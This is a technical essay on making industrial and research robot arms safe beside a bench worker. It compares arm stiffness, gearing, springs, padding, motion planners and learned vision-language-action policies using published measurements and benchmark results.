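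Cutting metal is the hardest job for a robot arm, because the metal pushes back on the tool. Wang and his co-authors, who worked at ABB, give a typical arm's stiffness as less than 1,000 newtons per millimetre and that of a computer-controlled milling machine as more than 50,000. When they milled aluminium with an ABB IRB 6400, a cut only 2 millimetres deep made the whole robot shake at 10 cycles a second. With the tool travelling in other directions, it cut 4 millimetres deep without trouble. *Experimental Characterization of Robot Arm Rigidity* (2012) attributes such shaking to the robot being only 5 to 10 times stiffer than the cutting process, whereas a milling machine is usually hundreds of times stiffer. *Robots in machining* (Verl, Valente and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 1.4 per cent of the industrial robots sold in 2016 were meant for cutting, grinding, milling or polishing.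 An arc-welding torch exerts almost no force on the arm, so welding depends mainly on repeatability.

Even very large arms shift under large forces. In *Milling using two mechatronically coupled robots*, Goebels, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) bolted together two robots that can each carry 290 kilograms and made them pull against each other with a force of 1,000 newtons. The joint between them moved by up to 2 millimetres. This shift stayed nearly constant along the tool's path, so software could correct for it.

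Industrial arms are therefore stiff compared with a human arm and soft compared with a machine tool. Most of the flexibility is in the gearboxes, according to Wang and colleagues, so thicker links would add weight without adding much stiffness. A stiff arm's accuracy is useful only if the robot has equally accurate information about the object it is reaching for. Albu-Schäffer and colleagues gave this as their reason for not making the DLR arm as rigid as an industrial one. A robot at the bench lacks such accurate information, because nobody knows where the worker's palm will be to within a centimetre.

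### How gears add mass

A rotor's contribution to the arm's effective mass grows with the square of the gear ratio, so the rotor that felt like 4 kilograms behind a 100:1 gearbox would feel like 0.04 kilograms behind a 10:1 gearbox.

That comparison flatters the low gear, because the motor now delivers a tenth of the torque. The designer needs a bigger motor, which has a bigger rotor. Bhatia, Mason and Johnson (2022), in *Reacting to Contact*, list several scaling laws for motors. In one that comes from the design of four-legged robots, a motor of length l and radius r has a mass proportional to l × r, a torque proportional to l × r², and a rotor inertia proportional to l × r³. The gearbox multiplies the torque by N and the inertia by N². Combining these gives:

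inertia felt at the joint ∝ (torque at the joint)² / motor mass

For a given joint torque and motor mass, an ideal joint feels equally heavy whether its gear ratio is low or high. Real gearboxes add their own inertia and friction, which favours low ratios. To make the joint feel lighter still, the designer has to use heavier motors and mount them near the base, where they move little, or run small motors hard in short bursts.

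AthenaZero, a two-armed robot with human proportions from the RAI Institute in Massachusetts, uses all of these methods. Its shoulder motors drive the joints through 5:1 gears, and each adds 0.00625 kg·m² of inertia, equivalent to 25 grams at half a metre. Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AthenaZero*, swung a 1-kilogram pendulum into its wrist and into the wrist of a Franka Research 3, a current high-geared research arm. From the recoil they calculated an effective mass of 0.83 kilograms for AthenaZero and 3.3 for the Franka. The peak forces were 124 newtons for AthenaZero and 208 for the Franka. With equal contact stiffness, the two-mass formula would predict a force about 30 per cent higher for the Franka, but the measured force was 68 per cent higher, so the arms' surfaces or gearbox friction presumably mattered too. The paper describes AthenaZero's effective mass as about an order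 of magnitude below that of conventional arms, but in this test it was about a quarter of the Franka's.

### Light arms with torque sensors

The DLR arm, the iiwa and the Franka keep their high gear ratios and save weight in the links and motors. Albu-Schäffer and colleagues mounted strain gauges on the output side of each gearbox to detect vibration that a sensor on the motor would miss. The controller uses that signal to oppose the vibration, which recovers some of the precision lost by making the structure lighter. In a trial movement, a joint under ordinary position control oscillated strongly, while the same joint with torque feedback from the gauges settled cleanly but responded somewhat more slowly.

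Torque feedback can also make the rotor feel lighter, because the motor assists a push as soon as the sensor registers it. Morgan and colleagues estimate that this can reduce the motor's apparent inertia by a factor of about 4 to 6 before the control becomes unstable. The feedback begins only after contact, so the arm's full physical inertia still determines the initial impact. Morgan and colleagues argue that commercial collaborative arms are safe because of programmed safeguards, not low inertia. In support, they calculate that the rotors more than double the effective mass of the high-geared arms they compared. The sensors and precise gearboxes are also expensive. Gealy and colleagues quoted 2019 prices of about $30,000 for a Franka and more than $67,000 for the KUKA arm.

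### Springs in the joints

In 1995 Gill Pratt and Matthew Williamson of MIT proposed putting a physical spring between the gearbox and the link, which they called a series elastic actuator. The spring's deflection multiplied by its stiffness gives the torque, so a position sensor on each side of the spring can replace a strain gauge. In a collision, only the link's momentum reaches the person at first. The rotor keeps turning and compresses the spring, which passes on the rotor's momentum more gradually.

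BioRob, a 4-kilogram arm from a German research project, combines such springs with cables that act as tendons. Schweitzer, Trommer and colleagues explain in *Safe Human Interaction with the Compliant Robot Arm BioRob* that the springs protect the gearboxes from shocks and the user from the motors' inertia. They also acknowledge that the arm would be unusable without a controller to suppress its oscillations. The arm's nominal load is half a kilogram, exactly the weight of the pump housing.

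A spring also delays the detection of a collision. In the collision model of Bhatia and colleagues, the force rises as the motor keeps advancing, and at speed v and stiffness k it takes a time of F / (k × v) to reach a detection threshold F. At half a metre per second, the force reaches a threshold of 20 newtons in 8 milliseconds if the stiffness is 5,000 newtons per metre. If the stiffness is 500, it takes 80 milliseconds, during which the motor drives the spring 4 centimetres further.

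The spring helps most when it isolates a heavy rotor whose mass would otherwise add to the impact, which was not the case in the DLR head impacts.

Variable-stiffness joints address the loss of precision by changing the spring's stiffness during the movement. The joint is stiff while the arm starts and stops, when it moves slowly and needs accuracy, and soft in the fast middle part, when a collision would do the most harm. Each joint typically needs a second motor, which adds weight and needs its own controls. The mechanism could also stick and leave the joint stiff at full speed, a fault that a fixed spring does not have. For the bench job, a lower speed limit would be the cheaper precaution.

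### Low gears and tendons

A low-geared joint gives way when pushed because its gearing adds little inertia or friction. Unlike a spring near the gripper, low gearing lightens contact along the whole arm. Morgan and colleagues calculate that AthenaZero's upper arm has about as much effective mass as the Franka's outer links. This matters at a bench, where a worker may lean into the robot's elbow.

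Precision falls. With AthenaZero's control loops set about 10 per cent below the point of instability, the average error at the gripper was 3 millimetres with no load and 12 millimetres with a 1.8-kilogram load.

Low gearing also makes the motors run hotter. If a designer replaces a 100:1 gearbox with a 10:1 gearbox and keeps the same motor, holding a given load takes ten times the motor torque and current. This produces a hundred times the heat, because heating rises with the square of the current. AthenaZero cannot hold more than 2 kilograms at full stretch for long, and its software intervenes when a motor exceeds 80 °C. Whoever installs such an arm has to decide what it should do when a motor overheats, because a low-geared arm without brakes falls on whatever is beneath it if it loses power, whereas a high-geared arm tends to stay roughly where it is.

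Tendons and belts let the designer move the motors toward the shoulder. Blue's belts cut the inertia about its shoulder by roughly 30 per cent. The Barrett WAM, an older research arm driven by cables, has all its motors in the base. Its mass beyond the shoulder is 4.8 kilograms, compared with 11 for the Franka and 4.5 for a human arm. But cables need careful routing and maintenance, and they create friction. Morgan's team drove AthenaZero's fingers through long sheathed cables from the torso, and the friction limited how hard the hands could grip.

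### Padding

Padding leaves the joints alone and works by lengthening the stop. If the pad and the flesh together behave like a spring, and the motors add nothing, the distance they must compress is:

compression = effective mass × speed² / permitted force

At half a metre per second, the 4-kilogram arm exceeded the 140-newton limit for a hand trapped against the bench top. By the formula, the contact must compress by 7 millimetres to keep the force within that limit. The hand supplies about 2 millimetres, so a pad that yields by 5 millimetres at 140 newtons would let the arm keep its speed. Foam cannot compress to nothing, so the pad must be thicker than 5 millimetres, perhaps a centimetre. For the 67-kilogram arm, the same calculation gives 12 centimetres of compression, so padding is a useful addition to a light arm but a poor way to make up for a heavy one.

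Padding has to be where the contact happens. A designer can wrap the links, but the pump housing remains bare metal. Soft material between the arm and its tool lets the tool move. Goebels and colleagues fitted rubber pads to their coupled robots as a safety measure, and suspected that the pads caused the extra deflection they saw during cutting.

### Whether a soft or light arm is a safe one

A spring that shields a person from the rotor can also store the motor's work and release it all at once. Suppose the gripper catches under the lip of the tray and the motor winds up the joint until the gripper pulls with 100 newtons. The stored energy is F²/(2k), where F is the force and k is the stiffness, so a softer spring holds more energy at the same force. The spring holds 0.5 joules if the stiffness at the gripper is 10,000 newtons per metre, and 5 joules if it is 1,000. If the gripper then slips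 free and the moving links have an effective mass of 2 kilograms, they can reach 0.7 metres per second with the stiffer spring and 2.2 with the softer one, before damping. The softer arm could therefore strike the worker at more than four times the commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second.

Limiting the motor's speed does not limit the link's speed, because the spring can move the link independently of the motor. A limit on how far the spring can wind up is needed. Schweitzer and colleagues set one in BioRob's software by capping the difference between the motor and joint positions, which also caps the stored energy.

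Low gearing reduces an arm's inertia, but it also lets the joints turn faster, which creates a different hazard. The first axis of KUKA's highly geared KR 16 turns at no more than 3.5 radians a second, while AthenaZero's shoulder motors can reach 66. AthenaZero threw a tennis ball at 30.8 metres per second. A hand moving at that speed with an effective mass of 0.83 kilograms would have nearly 400 joules of kinetic energy, compared with half a joule for the 4-kilogram arm at its bench speed. Low inertia reduces the harm only at a given speed, so a light arm that can move this fast needs a dependable speed limit even more than a heavy, slow one does.

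### Whether sight can replace precision

The argument for imprecise hardware is that a robot that can see its errors and correct them does not need a mechanism precise enough to prevent them. Gealy and colleagues suggested in 2019 that high repeatability may matter less for learned methods with visual feedback. *RoboCopilot* (2025) applies the same argument to an arm with gear ratios between 9:1 and 40:1 and some play in its gears. The human arm is a precedent, since it is not very accurate on its own and people use their eyes to correct it.

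A policy can use camera images to correct errors that last long enough to be seen. If the arm sags by 12 millimetres, the sag is still there in the next image and the policy can raise its target. But a policy that issues ten commands a second cannot cancel a shake of ten cycles a second, because each correction arrives a full cycle late. Visual feedback can therefore compensate for poor repeatability in slow work, but not for an arm that lacks the stiffness milling requires.

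Recent results show that steady errors are common and largely correctable. *APEX* (2026) reports that arms deviate systematically from the commands of learned policies. It adds a software layer between policy and controller that adjusts the commands according to how the arm responds. The layer cut tracking error by 41 per cent when the robot replayed demonstrations, and it raised task success by 5 to 26 percentage points across four classes of policy. In *PolicyIK* (2026), a network trained by trial and error uses the measured gripper pose to correct the joint targets. On a real arm, it held the gripper within 1 millimetre and 0.2 degrees of its target for five seconds on more tasks than classical controllers did.

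Positioning a part by vision is difficult below a millimetre. If a camera spreads 60 centimetres of bench over 640 pixels, each pixel covers almost a millimetre, and the part often hides the hole during an insertion. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence found in *RL Token* (2026) that VLAs often struggle "in the last millimeter". They trained a small additional network on the real robot to do the hardest part of each task, which raised success in a screw-insertion task from 20 to 65 per cent within a few hours. *VLA-Precision* (2026) also uses real-world training for insertions that need a precision of 0.25 to 0.35 millimetres.

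Touch matters more than practice in the tightest fits. *ReTac-ACT* (2026) compares three policies on insertions that differ in clearance, the gap between a part and its hole.

| Policy | Success at 3 mm clearance | Success at 0.1 mm clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, no touch | 20% | 0% |
| ACT, no touch | 40% | 15% |
| ReTac-ACT, with touch | 90% | 80% |

The two policies without touch also failed to grasp the part in 70 and 40 per cent of attempts, whatever the clearance, so precision explains less of the difference in the table than it seems to. The drop from 40 to 15 per cent as the hole tightens is better evidence of the limits of sight. With touch, *From Reach to Insert* (2026) reaches 67 per cent at a clearance of 0.05 millimetres. *InsertAnything* (2026) goes down to 0.02 millimetres with a policy that receives the force at the fingertips and a calibrated target position,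 which means someone has already measured where the hole is. Both clearances are no larger than the repeatability of a rigid industrial arm, but a success rate of 67 per cent is far too low for a production line.

Softness helps during such an insertion because a peg that touches the rim can slide sideways into the hole instead of jamming, but poorly chosen softness can work worse than stiffness. In one benchmark in *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026), a stiff controller succeeded in 90.9 per cent of trials, a simple compliant one in 37.5 per cent, and one that adjusted its commands to the measured force in 93.8 per cent.

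Low mass, as distinct from low stiffness, seems to help learning directly. In *When Robots Outweigh Objects*, Park, Bronars and Agrawal (2026) trained simulated robots of different masses to push a T-shaped block. They matched the controllers so that every robot moved identically in free space. Policies trained by reinforcement learning succeeded at every combination of masses, but behaviour cloning got worse as the robot became heavier relative to the block. A heavy robot pushing a light block needed 16 times as many demonstrations to match a light robot pushing a heavy one.

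Their explanation is that a small error in the target position jolts the block with an acceleration proportional to m_robot / (m_robot + m_object). For the half-kilogram housing, that fraction is 0.89 with a 4-kilogram arm and 0.62 with one as light as AthenaZero's. The effect also appeared when they simulated a real arm and changed only the inertia its motors reflect through the gears. A lighter arm, which is safer for the worker's hand, may therefore also make it easier to train a policy from demonstrations.

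The bench job does not need sub-millimetre precision, so a low-geared arm would do. The arm can be off by a centimetre at the handover and, if its gripper opens a little wider than the housing, by a few millimetres at the tray. Even a fixed program could run the arm if the tray never moved, but the learned policy is needed when the tray shifts or the worker's hand is somewhere new.

However, software that corrects tracking error can undo the arm's softness. A hand blocking the gripper may produce much the same error as sag, and unless something caps the correction, the software moves the target further past the hand and the force rises. Bronars and colleagues found this effect when a policy made a softly controlled arm behave stiffly. An engineer can check for it by holding the gripper back with a force gauge for several seconds, with the policy and every correcting layer running, to see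 whether the force levels off.

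## Choosing between a fixed program, a motion planner and a learned policy

Even a soft, light arm moves to whatever targets it is given. At the bench, those targets can come from the technician's fixed program, a motion planner that computes a new path for each delivery, or a learned policy. The choice determines what an assessor can know before the arm moves and what the arm does when the tray or the worker's hand is somewhere unexpected.

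### The fixed program

With a fixed program, the assessor can read the whole motion in advance, but the motion does not adapt to changes on the bench. If someone knocks the tray 3 centimetres to the right, the gripper goes to the old position and either closes on nothing or comes down on the rim of a housing. Unless a separate sensor checks the grasp, the arm then completes the cycle with an empty gripper. If the worker's hand is in the path, the arm hits it at the programmed speed.

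A programming fault usually recurs at the same point in every cycle. If a technician has taught a point too close to a fixture, the arm scrapes the fixture on the first run, and the technician can find the instruction and correct it. A tray or a hand can be in the wrong place on any cycle, but the arm's response is easy to predict because the arm makes the same motion regardless.

### How a planner checks a path

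A motion planner needs a model of the arm and of everything around it. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual methods. Six joint angles describe the pose of a six-jointed arm, so each pose is a point in a six-dimensional space, which engineers call the configuration space. Obstacles become forbidden regions of that space, and the planner has to find a path from the start to the goal that avoids them.

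The boundaries of these regions have no simple formula, so the planner tests individual poses. One common method is to grow a rapidly-exploring random tree. The planner picks a pose at random, extends a line toward it from the nearest pose already in the tree, and keeps the line if the arm would hit nothing along it. It repeats this until a branch reaches the goal.

To test a pose, the software computes where every link of the arm would be and checks whether simplified shapes, such as spheres and boxes, overlap the obstacles. It starts with coarse shapes and switches to finer ones where something is close. These tests take about 90 per cent of the computing time in planners of this kind.

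A planner that checks a path for collisions only at intervals can miss a thin obstacle between two tested poses. If no part of the arm travels more than 2 centimetres between tested poses, the planner could still miss a finger, but enlarging every obstacle in the model by 1 centimetre would prevent this. Some planners check the continuous motion instead.

Tree planners are "probabilistically complete", which means that if a path exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the planner keeps sampling. This doesn't limit how long the search takes, and it has no bearing on whether the path is safe. The worker's protection comes from the collision test, which ensures that the finished path touches nothing in the model. This holds on the real bench only if the model has every obstacle in the right place, nothing moves before the arm arrives, and the arm follows the path closely. A worker's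 hand moves throughout the shift, which breaks the second condition, and the model often omits the hand or has it in the wrong place, which breaks the first.

*MoMa-NMP* (Kan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two classical planners depend on an accurate model of the room, using an arm mounted on a wheeled base. In simulation, where the planners had the exact geometry of cluttered rooms, the tree planner RRTConnect solved 85.3 per cent of nearly 10,000 problems, and cuRobo, which runs on graphics processors, solved 46.9 per cent. Both had a collision rate of 0.0 per cent, so they failed only when they did not find a path. On the real robot, the planners had to work from the first camera and laser view of the room, and RRTConnect's success rate fell to 21.3 per cent and cuRobo's to 28.8 per cent.

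Replanning as new images arrived made collisions more frequent. The software removed points near the robot from the sensor data, which also removed some nearby obstacles. At the bench, a filter like this could delete the worker's hand from the robot's model of its surroundings just as the gripper reached it.

When a planner finds no path, it reports the failure and the arm waits. If the planner's stored model of the scene is missing an object, the arm can hit that object while following a path that passed every test. An engineer can diagnose the collision by comparing the model with the actual bench. Dalal, Khaky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural MP* that planners that sample at random can produce entirely different paths for the same scene. Replacing a fixed program with such a planner therefore means that the worker no longer sees a familiar, repeated motion, even if no neural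 network is involved.

### Neural motion planners

RRTConnect, a motion planner that searches for a path, needed 12.5 seconds on average for the room-scale problems it solved. A neural motion planner replaces this search with a learned policy that takes a goal and a three-dimensional scan of the scene and outputs joint movements.

Developers usually train a learned policy for motion planning to imitate a classical planner. Dalal and colleagues generated a million simulated scenes containing shelves, cabinets and household objects, and used a classical planner with access to the exact geometry to solve them. They then smoothed the paths and trained a network to reproduce them from a scan of the scene. On 48 tasks with a real arm, the network alone succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.9 per cent for the classical planner when it had 80 seconds per task.

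The team then had Neural MP draw 100 candidate paths from its network and choose the one where the robot's body would overlap the fewest scanned points, which raised the success rate to 95.8 per cent. Much of Neural MP's advantage therefore came from restoring a collision check. In a separate test, with obstacles added while the arm was moving, it succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time.

In *Deep Reactive Policy* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a network on 10 million paths from cuRobo. In some of these paths an obstacle blocked the goal, and the network learned to stop as close to the goal as possible without contact. The table gives success rates in simulation, where success means reaching the goal without a collision.

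| Scene | cuRobo with exact obstacle models | Network alone | Network with avoidance module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles | 83.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Obstacle appears suddenly | 59.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Obstacles move around the scene | 39.5% | 32.0% | 75.5% |
| Obstacle approaches after the arm reaches its goal | 3.0% | 0.3% | 65.3% |

The network was trained without moving obstacles and handled them badly. The improvement in the last two rows comes from a module with no learned parts. It compares successive scans to find points that have moved, then shifts the arm's goal away from the nearest one. The shift grows as that point gets closer and approaches faster. Adding the module to cuRobo raised its scores in those rows to 51.5 and 54.5 per cent. On a real arm, the network alone failed every trial with a moving obstacle, while the complete system succeeded in 70 per cent of trials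 of one type and 93 per cent of the other.

Classical planning still works better than a learned policy when the robot has an exact model of its surroundings and nothing around it moves. On an older benchmark of fixed scenes, the classical planner cuRobo solved 99.8 per cent of the problems, while the learned Deep Reactive Policy solved 83.7 per cent.

Kan and colleagues' 2026 neural planner computes a new chunk 12 times a second. In simulation it reached the goal in 87.0 per cent of trials and hit something in 12.3 per cent, so nearly all its failures were collisions. On the real robot it succeeded in 62 of 80 trials, far more often than either classical planner, but all 18 failures were collisions. Some were with chairs, which were unlike anything in its training, and others were with obstacles almost completely hidden from the sensors. *SAMP* (2025), another neural planner, had an 81 per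 cent success rate and a 7 per cent collision rate in its test scenes.

For a worker, the type of failure matters as much as the rate. A classical planner with a correct model fails by leaving the arm where it is, while a neural planner fails mostly by moving the arm into something. *Motion Planning Networks* (Qureshi, Miao and colleagues, 2019) showed that combining a neural planner with a classical one can keep theoretical worst-case guarantees and still save much of the computing time. Those guarantees depend on a correct model, as the classical planner's do.

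### How a learned policy goes wrong

A VLA at the bench has no explicit model of its surroundings, and nobody gives it a goal pose. Before the arm moves, the assessor knows how often the policy succeeded in trials and what limits the layers beneath it impose, but cannot check the path because the policy generates it in chunks as it runs.

The network also returns a chunk of actions for any image, however unfamiliar, so a fault seldom produces an error message. The fault may instead appear as an odd detour or a missed grasp once in several hundred cycles, and an engineer can reproduce it reliably only with the recorded images and random numbers from that cycle.

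Unfamiliar inputs are the most basic cause of failure. Demonstrations of the handover show a tray, a housing and a waiting palm, but rarely a forearm lying across the tray. Zhang and colleagues say safety lags in VLAs partly because there is little data on failures and near misses.

Small mistakes can also compound. A mistake takes the arm slightly outside the situations in the demonstrations, where the next command is likely to be worse. Suppose the policy makes T decisions per handover, each with a small probability ε of a mistake. If it recovers immediately, it makes ε × T wrong decisions on average. In the worst case, every decision after a mistake is also wrong. The average is then close to ε × T²/2 as long as mistakes are rare, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of wrong decisions. With 50 decisions and a mistake probability of one in a thousand, the worst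 case averages about 1.3 wrong decisions per handover, compared with 0.05 if the policy recovers immediately.

Developers can reduce collisions by training a learned policy on corrections to its own mistakes. Kan and colleagues' planner collided in 34.1 per cent of simulated trials after training by imitation alone. The researchers then let the network move the simulated robot while a conventional controller, which had access to the exact geometry, corrected its commands. Training on these corrections cut the collision rate to 12.3 per cent.

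A policy that starts from random numbers can change its approach between one chunk and the next. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a chunk that goes over an obstacle, followed by one that goes under it. Jumping from one to the other requires a very high acceleration. Averaging overlapping chunks reduces the jolt, but it can produce a bad path even when both chunks are good. If one chunk passes to the left of the worker's hand and the next to the right, their average may go through it.

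The same researchers ran π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on a real two-armed robot, averaging its overlapping chunks and adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. The arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop, which was separate from the policy. The same policy ran normally at both delays when the researchers joined the chunks in a different way, so the oscillation came from combining averaging with delay.

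Their alternative, real-time chunking, keeps the commands that the arm will execute while the network computes, and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them. In their trials, the added delay did not slow the robot's work. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) reports that this and similar methods perform much worse at high latency in a simulated benchmark, so the result may not hold for every policy and task.

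### How far the arm travels between decisions

An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres between decisions if its policy decides ten times a second. It travels farther if the policy executes several commands from each image. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes this procedure as open-loop, meaning that nothing the cameras record in the meantime affects the motion.

Computing time adds to this distance. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts the typical latency of large VLAs at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In the worst case, the worker's hand enters the path just after the camera has taken an image. If the arm keeps moving while the network computes, the distance it travels before its commands can reflect the hand is:

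distance = speed × (time between images + latency)

Like the bench policy, Black and colleagues' version of π0.5 outputs actions in one-second chunks. Robots commonly execute half of each chunk. Computing and network delays add about 0.12 seconds.

| Time between images | Latency | Distance at 0.5 m/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | none | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 10 cm | 20 cm |
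| 0.5 s (half a chunk) | 0.12 s | 31 cm | 62 cm |
| 1 s (a whole chunk) | 0.12 s | 56 cm | 112 cm |

The arm carries the housing only about 60 centimetres. At 1 metre per second, a policy that executes half of each chunk could finish the carry without responding to a hand that entered the path just after the carry started. These distances do not include braking.

Some systems hold the arm still while the network computes, which removes latency from the formula but makes the motion halting. The pauses can be short, as in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which reports a latency of 80 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card. *VLASH* (2025) keeps the arm moving and gives the network a prediction of where the arm will be when the new commands start. That corrects for the arm's movement, but the network still uses an older image of the worker's hand.

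### Tests with changed cameras, lighting and objects

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a named can of soup. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies trained only on the original tasks. It used 10,030 altered versions of those tasks, with changes such as a moved camera or a different starting pose for the arm.

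Researchers have since run newer policies on the same benchmark. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for ABot-M0, and the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports them for iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni.

| Policy | Source | Original tasks | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Lighting changed | Objects moved or added |
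|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| π0.5 | Wang, Rao and colleagues | 96.5% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 96.8% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Wang, Rao and colleagues | 97.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 94.9% | 74.9% |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 79.1% |
| iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni | *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* | – | 84.8% | 85.5% | 98.4% | 91.2% |

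Learned policies have improved a lot in a year, but success on the original tasks still doesn't reliably predict success on the altered ones. The success rates of the six policies in IndustrialVLA-Bench differ by less than 2 percentage points on the original tasks. With the camera moved, their average success rate falls to 58 per cent, and individual rates are as low as 40 per cent.

Most of these policies cope well with a change of lighting, but an integrator still has to test for it. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with 77.2 per cent success when the camera was moved and only 53.5 per cent when the lighting was changed. A different household benchmark, *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), moved the robot's base. Success started at 73.8 per cent and fell by 7.5, 15.0 and 26.3 percentage points as the shift grew.

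Training a policy on the variations it handles badly can remove much of the weakness. *ZimaBlue* (2026) raised one policy's success rate with a moved camera from 58.1 to 95.4 per cent by training on LIBERO-Plus's own examples. At the bench, it would be sensible to bolt the camera down and also train on displaced views, though neither precaution covers a variation that nobody anticipated.

Fei and colleagues also found that several policies ignored extra objects but failed when the target itself moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised its position. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), two policies that had done well in the familiar layout scored 0 per cent on all five tasks after objects were swapped. A bench policy with this weakness would reach for the tray's usual place even if the worker had pushed the tray aside and was resting a hand in its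 place.

Instructions sometimes had little effect. OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was left blank. When the researchers named a different object, the policies tended to carry out the original task anyway. A worker therefore cannot rely on typing "wait" to stop a policy unless it has passed a test of obeying that instruction.

In another test, the researchers blacked out the main camera and left only the wrist camera working. Three policies still completed 43 to 67 per cent of their tasks. At the bench, the main camera may be the only one that shows the worker's arms and face, so a policy could keep delivering housings after losing its view of the worker. Some other device has to detect a failed camera and stop the arm.

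All these tests make the change before the robot starts. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) made it as the gripper approached its target, which is closer to what happens at a bench. It tested 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated trials, with each pair identical until the change. Success rates fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and the policies failed in 20.8 to 56.1 per cent of the cases they had solved without a change. Moving the target or its destination was among the most damaging changes.

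Outdated chunks explain only part of the drop in success. In at least 87.7 per cent of trials, the policy received a new image after the change, yet many of those trials still failed. The researchers also varied how often the policies received images, and the change reduced success at every setting. To react quickly, a policy needs frequent images and must also have learned how to respond to them.

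Placing an obstacle in the arm's approach path lowered the policies' task completion rates by only 1.8 to 8.3 percentage points. This small drop is weak evidence of safety, because a policy that pushes an obstacle aside can still complete its task. If the obstacle were a person's hand, the arm could injure it in a trial that the benchmark scores as a success.

### The case for the learned policy

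These results compare learned policies with their own best performance, and the policies look much better when compared with a fixed program. MolmoAct2, the strongest policy in the LIBERO-MAX tests, solved 80.3 per cent of all cases without a change, and its success rate fell by 26.6 percentage points when the target or destination moved. A fixed program would fail every time the target moved beyond the gripper's tolerance.

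The advantage matters most when a person is in the way. A fixed program moves the arm at the same speed whether or not there is a hand above the tray. A policy can wait for the hand to leave, go around it, or bring the housing to wherever the palm is. If the demonstrators slowed down near people, the policy may have learned to do the same, whereas the technician can slow a programmed arm only where a hand seems likely. In one of Yang and colleagues' real-world tasks, which a fixed program without sensors could not do, the arm had to wait in front of a closed drawer, avoid a human operator and reach in once the drawer was open.

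The ability to recover from mistakes is also a safety benefit. Black and colleagues observed that π0.5 generally kept retrying after a failed attempt. When a programmed arm misses a housing, someone may have to reach in, straighten the tray and restart the cycle. Each intervention brings hands close to a machine that may be about to move, as in the light-beam sensor accident OSHA describes. A policy that picks up the housing on the second attempt avoids some of these interventions.

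The benefit depends on how often the policy reacts correctly. Suppose the arm makes 500 deliveries per shift and the worker's hand is in its path on one in every hundred. A fixed program would hit the hand five times a shift. In Deep Reactive Policy, the better of the two real-world results for moving obstacles was 93 per cent. A policy that avoided the hand at that rate would hit it about once every three shifts, which is far less often but still dozens of times a year. The arm would have to be harmless on contact, or separate equipment would have to stop it in time. An assessor should set the speed and force limits as if the policy did not react at all.

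The bench job could combine a learned policy, which chooses the varying grasp and handover positions, with a planner, which computes and checks the path between them. A bad output from the policy would then send the gripper to the wrong place, but not through the fixtures in the planner's model. That model would not include the worker's hand unless a sensor added it, and the arm would again depend on the policy near the tray and the worker's palm. Slowing down is most useful in those two places, and it would add little time because they make up only a small part of the 60-centimetre carry.

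## Making the robot yield when it is touched

The gripper will sometimes touch a hand at the tray or the worker's palm, however slowly the arm moves. The arm's mass and speed determine what happens in the first few milliseconds after contact. After that, the outcome depends on the low-level controller, which can make the arm push harder, hold a steady force or give way.

### Impedance control

A position loop keeps raising the motor's torque against a blocking hand until the motor reaches its limit. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) applies the manufacturer's torque limits for the Franka Panda in a simulation, including 87 newton-metres for each of the first four joints. Half a metre from the joint, that torque produces a force of 174 newtons, so even this light arm could exceed the 140-newton limit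 for a trapped hand by pressing steadily.

Impedance control, which Neville Hogan introduced in 1985, avoids this by giving the arm a chosen mass, spring and damper. Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues, in *Safe Acting and Manipulation in Human Environments*, give its equation:

outside force = M × (acceleration error) + D × (speed error) + K × (position error)

Each error is the difference between the gripper's actual and commanded motion. The engineer chooses the damping D and the stiffness K, and in principle also the mass M. When the arm has stopped against a hand and the target is not moving, only the stiffness term remains, so the force is K times the distance to the target and does not grow however long the hand stays there.

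The controller has to command torque instead of position, and the torque sensors in the DLR arm's joints help it do so accurately. The engineers left M at that arm's real mass to preserve passivity, the property that the controller cannot put more energy into a contact than it has received or stored.

### The trade-off between force and sag

With a soft setting, the gripper presses less hard on a hand holding it 5 centimetres off its target, but it also holds a 1-kilogram load less well if the controller does not know about the load.

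| Stiffness | Force when held 5 cm off target | Energy in the virtual spring | Sag under an unknown 1 kg load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 N/m | 100 N | 2.5 J | 0.5 cm |
| 200 N/m | 10 N | 0.25 J | 4.9 cm |

The force is proportional to the stiffness K and the sag is inversely proportional to it, so their product is constant and no choice of K improves both. The only way to reduce the sag without making the robot press harder is to account for the load in the controller.

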